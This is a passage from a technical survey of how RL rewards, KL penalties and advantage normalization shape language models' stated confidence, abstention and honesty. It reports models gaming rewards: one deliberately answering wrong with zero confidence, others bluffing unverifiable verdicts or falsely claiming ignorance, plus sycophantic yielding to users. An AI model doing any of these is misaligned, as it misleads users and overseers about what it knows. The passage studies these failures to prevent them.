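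The correlation between stated and scaled token confidence was between 0.32 and 0.43, so one accounts for only 10% to 19% of the variation in the other. With raw token probabilities, which a regularizer acts on, the share falls to between 2% and 5%. These correlations are across questions within one finished model, so they don't show what would happen to stated confidence if training changed the probabilities.

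Token confidence and stated confidence together also predicted abstention better than either did alone. For GPT-4o, a statistical model of abstention based on token confidence and features of the question had a pseudo-R² (a measure of fit in which higher is better) of 0.153. Using stated confidence instead gave 0.148, and using both gave 0.215. The other three language models showed the same pattern.

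Kumaran and colleagues could predict Gemma's stated confidence best from its activations in layers 37 to 40, and less well from later layers. Their predictions of its token confidence kept improving up to the final layer. Stated confidence may therefore come from an intermediate state rather than the final probabilities. If so, a regularizer that mostly rescales the last layer, as weight decay can, might change token confidence a great deal with very little effect on stated confidence.

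### Stated confidence as a sign of commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a follow-up by one of the same researchers, suggests that stated confidence may not mainly be an estimate of accuracy. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. After giving its rating, each model had to decide whether to show its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

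Kumaran found that stated confidence predicted whether the model stood by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Token confidence predicted both about equally well.

This gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever the estimate falls below a threshold, its decisions will closely match the estimate, even when the estimate is wrong. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. If the remainder were only noise, it should predict nothing. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted the later decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

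That test depends on token confidence being a good measure of the model's evidence for its answer. In reasoning models it often isn't, because the probability of the final answer is close to 1 once the reasoning has reached a conclusion. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than token confidence in four of the seven comparisons with these models. The gap between commitment and correctness still appeared in 15 of 16 tests of reasoning models, but its explanation is less certain there. The rating and the decision may also agree because the model makes both by rereading its own answer, so that the same misjudgement affects both.

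Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B support Kumaran's interpretation. Just after the model had answered, and before it was told that it could abstain, its activations predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether its answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran also took a direction linked to stated confidence, removed the part it shared with token confidence, and steered the model along what remained. Steering toward low confidence made the model abstain more often.

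If a model's stated confidence reflects its commitment to an answer, a regularizer could make the model's probabilities more accurate without making its stated confidence more accurate. Kumaran suggests that instruction tuning and RL may reward a suitable tone whether or not the answer is correct, but did not test this.

### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Reward models are one plausible source of such a tone. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested two of them on RewardBench, a set of paired responses in which one is known to be better. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to each response, with a random score of 7 to 10 for high confidence and 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this line, both models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, whether the response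 was good or bad. When the better response carried the low score and the worse one the high score, the models rewarded the worse response more highly far more often than they did without the confidence lines.

To see how this bias affects training, Leng and colleagues trained Llama3-8B with PPO in several ways. The table shows the calibration and discrimination of the model's stated confidence when it answered without reasoning first.

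| Training | CommonsenseQA, ECE | CommonsenseQA, AUROC | TruthfulQA, ECE | TruthfulQA, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.589 | 0.461 | 0.551 |
| PPO, prompts never ask for confidence | 0.173 | 0.582 | 0.425 | 0.544 |
| PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.222 | 0.511 | 0.548 | 0.525 |
| PPO with a corrected reward model | 0.121 | 0.557 | 0.399 | 0.581 |
| PPO with a corrected reward calculation | 0.046 | 0.584 | 0.349 | 0.486 |

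The third row shows the effect of the bias, because only there could the ordinary reward model give higher rewards for high confidence scores. On CommonsenseQA, the model in that row was wrong 22.5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.222, close to the 0.225 it would have had if it always claimed full confidence. On two other test sets, the ECE equalled the error rate exactly and the AUROC was 0.5, so the model's stated confidence no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

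Ordinary PPO, in the second row, did not have this effect. It improved Llama's ECE on four of the six test sets but slightly worsened Mistral-7B's on five. RLHF may therefore damage stated confidence most when the training includes statements of confidence. With a small KL penalty, even a slight preference for assertion can do this damage, as in the earlier hedging example.

The corrected reward model learned from extra examples to prefer high scores on good responses and low scores on bad ones. The corrected calculation leaves the reward model alone and removes the confidence line before scoring. If $\hat r$ is the resulting score, $\Delta$ a running average of past scores and $s$ the stated confidence from 0 to 1, the reward is

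$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \Delta)(s - 0.5)$$

When the model claims full confidence, a response that scores one point above average gains another point, and a response that scores one point below average loses another point. Both corrections lowered ECE on all six test sets and left accuracy and general helpfulness about the same.

However, this bonus is not a proper scoring rule. It is linear in $s$, so the best value to state is always 0 or 1. The correction also made Llama's stated confidence no better than chance at identifying correct answers on TruthfulQA, even though its ECE was the lowest. Both reward models in the original test date from 2024 or earlier, so the bias may be weaker or stronger in current ones.

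### Rewarding accurate statements

Developers can also reward a model directly for stating its confidence accurately. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a reward of $1-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $-c^2$ for a wrong one, where $c$ is the stated confidence. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2$$

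This is highest at $c = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right and making that chance as high as possible.

On factual questions, expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. In a broader comparison, the share of wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.5 fell from 88.5% to 3.2%. Temperature scaling reduced it only to 69.4%.

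The trained model's stated confidence helped distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, was 0.166 (lower is better). A model that always stated 35.8% could produce the same figures as those above, but its Brier score would be 0.230.

The training mainly changed the probabilities of the digits that state the model's confidence, and hardly changed those of the reasoning before them. So a model's stated confidence can change greatly while its answer probabilities stay almost the same. Most experiments on regularizers have tested only for changes in the probabilities.

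### How the shape of the reward biases the statement

Several rewards are highest when a model states its true probability, but they punish errors differently. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, compared a range of them. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. From their formulas, we can calculate how much expected reward a model loses by overstating or understating its confidence by 20 points:

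| Reward | Loss from saying 80% | Loss from saying 40% |
|---|---|---|
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| Squared error, as in Guo, Gu and colleagues | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.077 | 0.038 |

A perfectly trained model would give 60% under all three. Real training leaves some errors, which should lean toward whichever side is penalized less. Tan and colleagues trained three small models from the Qwen and Gemma families and found this pattern in nearly every test. Models rewarded only for right answers, not for accurate confidence, were the most overconfident.

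The weight on calibration also matters. If a developer doubles the squared-error terms, the expected reward for an honest attempt becomes $p(2p-1)$, which is negative when the chance of success, $p$, is below 50%. A model can then do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns a reward of 0. Qwen2.5-3B learned to do this. On one set of math problems, its accuracy fell to practically zero, and it sometimes answered "Unknown". On a reading task, accuracy was 53% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, compared with 63% and 21% when training rewarded only right answers.

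Rewards without this loophole mostly preserved accuracy, but the Brier-log hybrid still lowered it from 53% to 33% on the easiest of those math problems. A developer who wants cautious statements may therefore have to give up some performance.

### Can training tie words to probabilities?

The methods above compare a model's stated confidence with the correctness of its answers. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* instead trained a model's stated confidence to match the uncertainty in its own sampled answers. On trivia questions, a model trained with a squared-error reward had an ECE of 15.7%, more than twice that of the model trained with this method, but it was slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On math problems, which were not part of the training, the ECE was 33.3% with the squared-error reward and 3.2% with this method.

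So training can link a model's words to its probabilities, but the targets came from the model as it was before this training. If a later stage changed the probabilities, the model's statements might not change with them.

The form of the training signal also affects how a model spreads probability over confidence scores. *LoVeC* (2025) trained models to attach such scores to long answers and looked at the probabilities of the possible scores. After RL, neighbouring scores had similar probabilities, while after SFT there was little or no such pattern. Ordinary cross-entropy treats all wrong scores alike, so when the target is 9, it doesn't favour 8 over 1. Uniform label smoothing doesn't either, since it gives 8 and 1 the same target probability.

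Another option is to measure confidence without relying on the model's words. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* found that a model trained to state its confidence gave different figures for responses that contained the same answer. The paper instead rewarded right answers for agreeing with the model's other sampled answers and wrong ones for disagreeing, then used the level of agreement as the measure of confidence. Average ECE for a Llama model fell from 0.173 to 0.108, and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. This improves the probabilities, but users see the improvement only if the developer samples many answers and displays the result.

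### How these effects compare with those of regularizers

The changes in calibration error can be set side by side, although the tests differ:

| Change in training | Confidence measured | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, Huang and colleagues, nine comparisons | Token | 0.04–0.35 | 0.01–0.13 |
| No division by the standard deviation in GRPO, Bereket and Leskovec | Stated | 0.29 | 0.04 |
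| Corrected reward calculation, Leng and colleagues, CommonsenseQA | Stated | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Squared-error reward, Guo, Gu and colleagues | Stated | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Matching sampled uncertainty, *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* | Stated | 0.42 | 0.07 |

Label smoothing can reduce the calibration error of a model's probabilities by as much as direct training reduces that of the confidence it states in words. These two kinds of confidence were weakly related in the models that Kumaran and colleagues tested, so we can't assume that a gain in one produces a similar gain in the other.

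Very few experiments, if any, vary label smoothing, dropout, weight decay, an entropy bonus or a KL penalty and then measure stated confidence or count hedges. Bereket and Leskovec's gene-forecasting experiment comes closest. Their change to GRPO had a large effect on the probabilities the model stated, but the reward in that task applied directly to those statements. The shift from "perhaps" to "so" during RLVR occurred in the model's reasoning, and its meaning was unclear.

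*Where to Look* (2026) varied a KL penalty and measured something related to uncertainty, though not the model's words. It trained a model to move toward a target viewpoint and decide when to stop. The rate of stopping errors rose from 2.4% after SFT to 10.9% after RL with $\beta = 0.05$ and 23.5% with the weaker penalty, $\beta = 0.01$. But the success rate also fell, from 24.8% to 15.0% and 9.4%, so the model may have become worse at the whole task, not just at judging when it was finished.

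Even the studies of stated confidence leave out most of what users see, because they measure ratings that the model gives on request, and users rarely request them. Users have to judge the model's confidence from words like "probably" or "certainly" in its answers. A model could give honest ratings and still write with the same assurance as before.

A direct test would be to fine-tune copies of one model at several smoothing rates, or train them by RL with several values of $\beta$, and give each copy the same questions. Researchers would record each copy's sampled answers, the confidence rating it gives when asked, and the hedges it uses unprompted. In the RL runs, a program should check the answers, so that confident wording itself earns no reward. Researchers could then see whether the wording changes on the same questions where the probabilities change, and whether it changes more when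 the answer is wrong.

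## Can a regularizer decide whether a model says "I don't know"?

RL can directly change how confident a model must be before it answers, because a developer can score "I don't know" differently from a wrong answer. The mathematics and the few relevant experiments suggest that, at the usual strengths, a KL penalty or an entropy bonus does little to prevent extreme results, even though both resist extreme policies.

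### Chow's rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores $-L$ and abstaining scores 0. If an answer has a probability $q$ of being right, giving it earns on average

$$m = q - L(1-q) = (1+L)\,q - L$$

This is positive when $q > L/(1+L)$, so the best policy answers above that threshold and abstains below it. C. K. Chow published this rule, now called Chow's rule, in 1970. The threshold is 0.5 with $L = 1$, 0.82 with $L = 4.5$, and 0.90 with $L = 9$. Kalai and colleagues recommend penalizing errors in this way, and several groups now use such scores as rewards in RL.

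Chow's rule describes the best policy, but training may not reach it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that RL with this reward can teach a model to abstain on everything, even with a KL penalty.

### How the reward and the KL penalty fade together

Let $a$ be the probability that the model answers, and let $v = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$ be the log-odds of answering, which training adjusts. Abstaining earns nothing, so the expected reward is $a\,m$, and its slope is

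$$\frac{d(a\,m)}{dv} = a(1-a)\,m$$

The usual penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has the slope

$$\frac{d\,\mathrm{KL}}{dv} = a(1-a)\,(v - v_{\text{ref}})$$

The push from the reward and the pull of the penalty both contain the factor $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.0099 when it answers 1% of the time. If answering loses reward on average, $v$ falls and both weaken.

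An entropy bonus fails for the same reason. Its slope is $-v\,a(1-a)$, so its pull back toward answering also disappears. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, avoids this because its slope, $a - a_{\text{ref}}$, lacks the factor $a(1-a)$. Che and colleagues swap the names of the two KLs, so they call this one "reverse KL".

The table shows how strongly each term pushes a model toward answering, per unit of the term's coefficient, when the reference model answers 88% of the time.

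| Current rate of answering | Reverse KL, the usual penalty | Entropy bonus | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.065 | 0.045 | 0.87 |
| 0.01% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.88 |

The shared factor cancels when we compare the usual penalty with the reward, so it doesn't make the penalty relatively weaker. The two balance where $m = \beta(v - v_{\text{ref}})$, which is the KL-regularized optimum again. Suppose that one switch controls every answer and that answering loses 2.6 points on average. To keep the model answering half the time, $\beta$ would have to be about 1.3, far above the 0.001 to 0.05 that Che and colleagues consider typical. So with a single switch, the model stops answering because $\beta$ is small.

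The fading matters more when the model could learn to answer some questions and not others. By the time it answers almost no questions, the gradient that would train it to distinguish the two kinds has also faded.

Forward KL doesn't restore good judgement either. In the same example, with $\beta = 0.01$, it would keep the model answering about 0.3% of the time, which at least leaves some answers to learn from.

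### What the collapse needs

Che and colleagues identify three conditions for the collapse, and in their analysis removing any one of them prevents it.

- Answering every question must lose reward on average, which means that the model's average accuracy is below Chow's threshold.
- The decision to answer must depend on a limited signal that all questions share. If the model could adjust each question separately, a small $\beta$ would bring it close to Chow's rule.
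- Abstaining must be an action that the model can choose during training.

For example, suppose that $L = 4.5$ and that the model has a 20% chance of being right on four questions out of five and a 95% chance on the fifth. Answering a hard question loses 3.4 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. The hard questions dominate the shared signal, so the model also becomes less likely to answer the easy ones.

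The training curve doesn't show the damage, because the reward rises almost to its maximum as the model stops answering. A model that answers 88% of these questions at random gets an average reward of −2.27, one that never answers gets 0, and the best possible policy gets only 0.145. Che and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, the average reward approaches zero roughly in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is training time.

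In their analysis, the silence is temporary. The model slowly learns to favour the questions worth answering, but the time this takes grows exponentially with how sharply it must separate them from the rest.

They also compared several kinds of training in a simulation. Half the questions had a 90% chance of a right answer and half had a 20% chance. They set $L = 4.5$ and the coefficient to 0.001. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered after training, by how well its internal signal separated the two groups of questions.

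| Internal signal | Best policy | Usual KL penalty | Penalty on distance in weights | Mandatory confidence report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.5 | 0 | 0 | 3.4 |
| Medium | 25.9 | 0 | 23.4 | 24.6 |
| Strong | 46.9 | 0 | 46.8 | 44.2 |

The third column of figures shows the results when the KL penalty is replaced by a penalty on the squared distance of the parameters from their starting values, which is similar to weight decay on an adapter. The gradient of this penalty has no factor of $a(1-a)$, so it does not vanish when the model stops answering. Here the choice of regularizer does determine whether the model answers, although the simulated model had only four parameters.

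### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues then fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on trivia questions. The model got 80% of the training questions right 15–35% of the time, and the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. They restricted the first token to two options, one that began an answer and one that ended the response with a refusal, so they could directly read the probability of answering. They put the KL penalty in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation.

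On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps in all three runs, and was at most 0.00002 by step 8,000. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it had stopped answering without losing its knowledge.

To find the cause, they repeated the runs, removing only the reward signal from the hard questions and keeping their KL penalty. The median probability of answering easy questions stayed at 1.000 at every check. At the end of training, the collapsed models had a reward gradient of zero and a KL gradient below $2\times10^{-10}$ on a fixed set of questions. The reward gradient in the comparison run was 108.

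The change shows that the reward on hard questions caused the model to stop answering easy ones. It doesn't measure how much the KL penalty slowed the collapse, because both versions kept the penalty. Che and colleagues did not compare values of $\beta$ or test forward KL in these runs.

A single run with Qwen2.5-7B also collapsed. This model was more cautious from the start and, when allowed to abstain, answered only 51% of the questions it could answer. Its median probability of answering fell within ten steps and stayed near 0.0001 for about 6,000 steps, then recovered between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median ended at 1.0, but the average was only 0.65, so the model still left many easy questions unanswered. Without the reward from the hard questions, the median rose to 0.93 within ten steps.

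Both models come from the same family, and Che and colleagues built the training mixture to meet their first condition. They point out that TruthRL, an earlier method with $L = 1$, reduced hallucination without runaway refusal. TruthRL's threshold is only 0.5, so its training data may well not have met that condition.

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) reports a similar collapse. Qwen3-1.7B-Base abstained on every training question when the fallback reward was set to 0.4. With the paper's proposed method, the same model abstained 58% of the time and succeeded 21% of the time. The collapsed baseline and Che and colleagues' runs both used RLOO, an RL method that compares each response with the average of the others in its group without dividing by the standard deviation.

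*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) removes the KL penalty from the decision to abstain. It adds an abstention token, and the usual penalty on that token would be undefined because the reference model gives it zero probability. The paper therefore calculates the penalty only over the other tokens and uses a fixed reward for abstaining to control how often the model abstains.

### A confidence report in place of abstention

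Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence $c$, and the developer replaces answers with "I don't know" after training if $c$ is below Chow's threshold. The reward is the squared-error one that Guo, Gu and colleagues used, with a constant added and a separate weight $\alpha$ on right answers:

$$r = \alpha Y + 1 - (Y-c)^2$$

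where $Y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the reported confidence is $2(q-c)$, which has no factor that fades as the model becomes cautious.

Tan and colleagues found that a model can get a higher reward by answering badly and reporting low confidence. The weight $\alpha$ must exceed 1 to prevent this, and the experiments used $\alpha = 2$.

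During training, the share of easy questions that the 1.5B model would answer at a threshold of 0.82 (its coverage) rose from 47% to 78–81%. Its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. The 7B model ended with 98% coverage, 94% accuracy and a Brier score of 0.05.

A small linear layer computed the confidence from the model's internal state, not from its words. Che and colleagues did not test whether the model's stated confidence would work as well. Kumaran found that stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness, which gives some reason to doubt that it would.

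### How normalization can replace the penalty

GRPO usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that one of $G$ responses answers and the others abstain. If the answer's reward is $r$, the group's average is $r/G$ and its standard deviation is $|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G$, so the answer's advantage is

$$A = \frac{r - r/G}{|r|\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \mathrm{sign}(r)\sqrt{G-1}$$

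The size of the reward cancels out. In a group of eight, a right answer worth 1 has an advantage of 2.65, and a wrong answer worth −4.5 has an advantage of −2.65. The average push toward answering is then proportional to $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$, as if the penalty were 1, so the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.5.

If the model has a 65% chance of getting a question right, answering loses 0.93 points on average under the intended reward, so the model should abstain. But once answers to that question become rare, the division trains the model to answer more often. When answers are common, training makes them less frequent, as the designer intended. Che and colleagues calculate that a model free to adjust each question separately would settle at a rate of answering on the order of $1/G$. For questions between the two thresholds, the group size would then determine how often the model abstains.

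The model learns nothing from a group in which it abstains every time, because all the advantages are zero. If it answers 0.1% of the time and the group size is eight, 99.2% of groups will contain only abstentions.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, found the same cancellation in every group with only two different rewards. If a share $\rho$ of the group gets the higher reward, the advantages are

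$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}$$

If a group contains six abstentions and two wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong answer gets −1.73, whether the penalty for an error is 0.1 points or 9. Without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, the advantages would be 2.25 and −6.75 for a penalty of 9, and 0.025 and −0.075 for a penalty of 0.1.

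He and colleagues wanted one model to follow whatever accuracy target a user wrote in the prompt. For a target $\tau$, they set the penalty to $\tau/(1-\tau)$, which makes Chow's threshold equal to $\tau$. In an earlier attempt with standard GRPO, the model abstained equally often at every target. They removed the division and trained Qwen3-4B-Base on math problems and on questions that required combining facts from several passages. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstention rate on test questions rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

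When He and colleagues restored the division, the abstention rates for different targets became nearly the same again. Doubling the group size from 8 to 16 in the earlier method did not help. These runs had no KL penalty or entropy bonus, so neither could have caused the difference. They ran each setting only once, but the gap between the versions was large.

Without the division, a few prompts with high targets can dominate training, because the penalty grows without limit as the target approaches 1. To prevent this, He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a target by $(1-\tau)^b$, with $b$ rising from 0 to 1 during training. This factor does not change Chow's threshold, but with $b$ fixed at 1 the model again failed to distinguish the targets, so rewards with the same best policy can produce different behaviour.

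The trained model also fell short of some accuracy targets. Its average accuracy of 81% was below the 90% set in the strictest prompts, and the largest shortfalls were on questions of factual knowledge.

The same cancellation can explain an abrupt change that *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found in TruthRL, which uses GRPO. Right answers scored 1, wrong ones −1, and the reward for abstaining varied between runs. When abstaining scored −1, the same as a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9 it answered far fewer questions, and further increases up to 0 made little difference. By Chow's reasoning, the model should abstain only below a 5% chance of being right if the reward is −0.9, and below a 50% chance if it is 0. With the division, both rewards lead to a threshold of 50% once answers are rare.

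*KARL* (2026) describes the corresponding failure early in training. Most groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In these groups, abstentions get a positive advantage whenever they earn more reward than wrong answers. The model may then abstain so often that the rewards within each group stop varying and learning halts.

*TIAR* (2026) proposes a reward for abstaining that depends on the question. If a share $\hat p$ of the model's attempts at a question are right, abstaining earns $1 - 2\hat p$, which is 1 when every attempt fails and −1 when every attempt succeeds. An attempt earns $2\hat p - 1$ on average, so the threshold for answering stays at 0.5. The new reward only doubles the gap in average reward between answering and abstaining, which strengthens the training signal on both sides of the threshold.

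### When the payoff ratio decides

Without the division, the rewards themselves may largely determine whether a model stays honest. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied training in which some claims are rewarded without being checked. In one task, the model judges whether a computer program is correct. It gets $b$ for writing "CORRECT", which no test can prove, and $r$ for writing "BUGGY" with an input on which the program fails. If the program is buggy, a model that bluffs by writing "CORRECT" always gets $b$, while one that honestly tries to show the bug gets $r$ only if its input works, with probability $p$.

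Whenever a group contains both a bluff and an attempt, the average push favours the attempt if $pr > b$ and the bluff if $pr < b$. Honesty should therefore survive when $pr/b > 1$. The same condition applies to abstention. If we add $L$ to every score, "I don't know" receives $b = L$ and a right answer receives $r = 1 + L$, so $pr/b = 1$ is Chow's threshold. In that case, collapse means that the model falsely claims ignorance.

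They tested the prediction in seven conditions. In the Datalog tasks, the model judges whether a statement follows from given facts and rules, with proofs two or three levels deep. "Sharpened" models had already gone through a round of RL that rewarded only claims with valid evidence. The last two columns show the nearest ratios at which every run with checked evidence collapsed or survived. A run collapsed if, at the end, the model was honest on at most 20% of the relevant test items, and survived if it was honest on at least 60%.

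| Task and starting model | $p$ before RL | $pr/b$, all collapsed | $pr/b$, all survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | None observed | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
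| Abstention, math problems | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. This is a strong result because the prediction uses only a success rate measured before training, but most of the limits in the table come from a single run.

The abstention condition supports Che and colleagues' findings in a more natural setting. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved grade-school math problems and ended each response with a number or "I don't know". Since it was right 70.1% of the time, the critical penalty was 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, the model abstained on 1–3% of held-out problems. At four times the penalty, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

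In some runs slightly below the threshold, the model kept answering because its accuracy improved. At 1.25 times the critical penalty, answering would be worthwhile only if the model was right more than 75% of the time. Its accuracy on the training problems passed 75% within 40 steps, and it still answered 94% of held-out problems at the end. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race because the success rate has to rise before the model attempts too few problems to learn from.

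A control experiment on Datalog supports this explanation. It rewarded honest claims at random, with the same average reward at the start, so better evidence did not increase the reward. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the runs with checked evidence survived and two finished between the two cutoffs, while all nine runs with random rewards collapsed.

### How questions affect one another

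The simple threshold misses what happens on the other items. On correct programs, "CORRECT" is the right verdict, and training on them also makes the model likelier to write it on buggy ones. Honesty rises from the first step only if

$$\frac{\tilde p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\tilde p$ is the success rate weighted toward items on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ measures the pull from the other items. Both change during training. In particular, $\kappa$ falls as the model settles on the right verdict for those items.

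With a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the coding model caught fell from 66% to zero, then rose to 39% at step 100. When the researchers trained it only on buggy programs, the share rose to 92% within ten steps, but by step 30 the model called every correct program buggy.

Setting the reward for "BUGGY" too high causes the same error. At a ratio of 3, the two coding models recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs, down from 80% and 74% before RL. Che and colleagues also found that training on some questions changed the answers to others. So a reward that is right for each question by itself can still produce bad behaviour when one model answers them all.

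Collapsed models can retain information that their answers no longer reflect. On the two-level Datalog task, a simple classifier fitted to the models' activations before RL still separated the two kinds of problem after RL, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Yet the models labeled nearly everything derivable. Similarly, Che and colleagues' models refused questions that they could still answer.

The order of training also matters. At the same payoff, the three-level Datalog model fell to 4–15% honesty, while the sharpened version stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Sharpening had raised the model's success rate, so it was now above the threshold at that payoff.

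### The effect of the optimizer

Bottman and Oblomkov trained with Adam, which updates the weights using a running average of past gradients, called momentum. It also divides each weight's step by roughly the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Momentum and this scaling can both affect whether a model recovers from an early fall in honesty, though neither is a regularizer in the usual sense.

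Momentum keeps pushing the model toward bluffing after the reward has begun to favour honesty. In five Datalog runs with ratios from 1.07 to 1.6, honesty reached its lowest point between steps 29 and 34. The step-by-step formula predicted that this would happen between steps 22 and 30 with momentum included, and between steps 13 and 26 without it.

To test the effect of Adam's normalization, they simulated the race with and without it. At a ratio of 0.93 on the two-level task, the simulation predicted a 15% chance of survival after 100 steps with the normalization and 59% without it. One of the two real runs survived. Both versions predicted certain survival at 0.95 after 160 steps and certain collapse at 0.80, so the normalization matters only close to the threshold.

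Adam's normalization is different from GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which Bottman and Oblomkov left out. They calculated that adding this division would move the threshold on the two-level task from about 1 to 0.77, but did not train a model to check.

### Reward or regularizer?

The three main studies used different regularizers and changed different things:

| Study | KL penalty | Entropy bonus | What it varied | Result |
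|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues, language models | Yes | No | Reward on hard questions | Silence on easy questions, or none |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Yes, coefficient 0.001 | No | Payoff ratio and checking | Collapse or survival |
| He and colleagues | No | No | Division by the standard deviation, reward scale | Abstention ignored or followed the target |

The reward is the better-supported cause of collapse. Changing it while the KL penalty stayed the same affected whether models answered or stayed silent, and whether they were honest. Advantage normalization can also be decisive, but it works by changing the reward signal rather than by keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.

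Bottman and Oblomkov's runs also show that a penalty that doesn't fade can still be too weak. They added the $k_3$ estimator to the loss, which Shah and colleagues showed amounts to a forward KL penalty on each token. Honesty still collapsed, as we would expect with such a small coefficient. For a single Datalog problem with their payoff of $b = 0.6$ and a ratio of 0.8, forward KL with a coefficient of 0.001 would balance the reward only when the model made an honest attempt about 0.8% of the time.

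Sampling weakens this protection further. If a model answers once in 10,000 responses, most batches contain no answer, and the $k_3$ penalty has almost no effect in those batches. When an answer appears, its contribution is thousands of times larger than usual, and common safeguards such as limits on gradient size may shrink it.

A stronger or different regularizer could still have a decisive effect. In Che and colleagues' simulation, replacing the KL penalty with a pull toward the starting weights did. None of the three studies varied the strength or direction of a KL penalty in a language model while keeping the reward for abstaining fixed.

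## Does staying close to the reference model stop a model from giving way to the user?

A model can give a correct answer and then abandon it when a user objects. Human raters may reward this, and the KL penalty is the usual protection against flaws in a reward. How much the penalty helps depends on which responses receive high rewards and how often the reference model already gives way.

### When should a model change its answer?

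A model should give way to a user only as far as the user's evidence supports, and agreeing beyond that point is sycophancy. Suppose a user writes "I think it's Sydney" to the model in the earlier capital-city example, which gives Canberra a probability of 0.665 and Sydney 0.245. If users are twice as likely to write this when Sydney is correct as when it isn't, Bayes' rule raises Sydney to 0.39 and lowers Canberra to 0.53. The model should be less sure but still answer Canberra. If the user instead supplies evidence that is 20 times as likely when Sydney is correct as when it isn't, Sydney rises to 0.87 and the model should change its answer.

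Tests of sycophancy rarely measure how a model responds to evidence. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as the rate at which a model endorses a false view that the user states or implies. This excludes agreement with users who are right, but includes cases where the model already shared the user's mistake. *Selective Generalization* (Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues) counts only cases where the model answers correctly when asked neutrally, which excludes errors caused by ignorance. A model that never changes its answer, even when given good evidence, could get a perfect score on either measure.

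### What the penalty does to agreement

Shapira and colleagues start from the optimum of the KL-penalized objective. Let $A$ be 1 if a response agrees with the user's false view and 0 if it corrects it. With $\beta$ as the penalty's coefficient (they use the same letter for its inverse), training changes the average rate of agreement by exactly

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\star}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[A] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\right)$$

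If $\beta$ is large, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and the change is approximately

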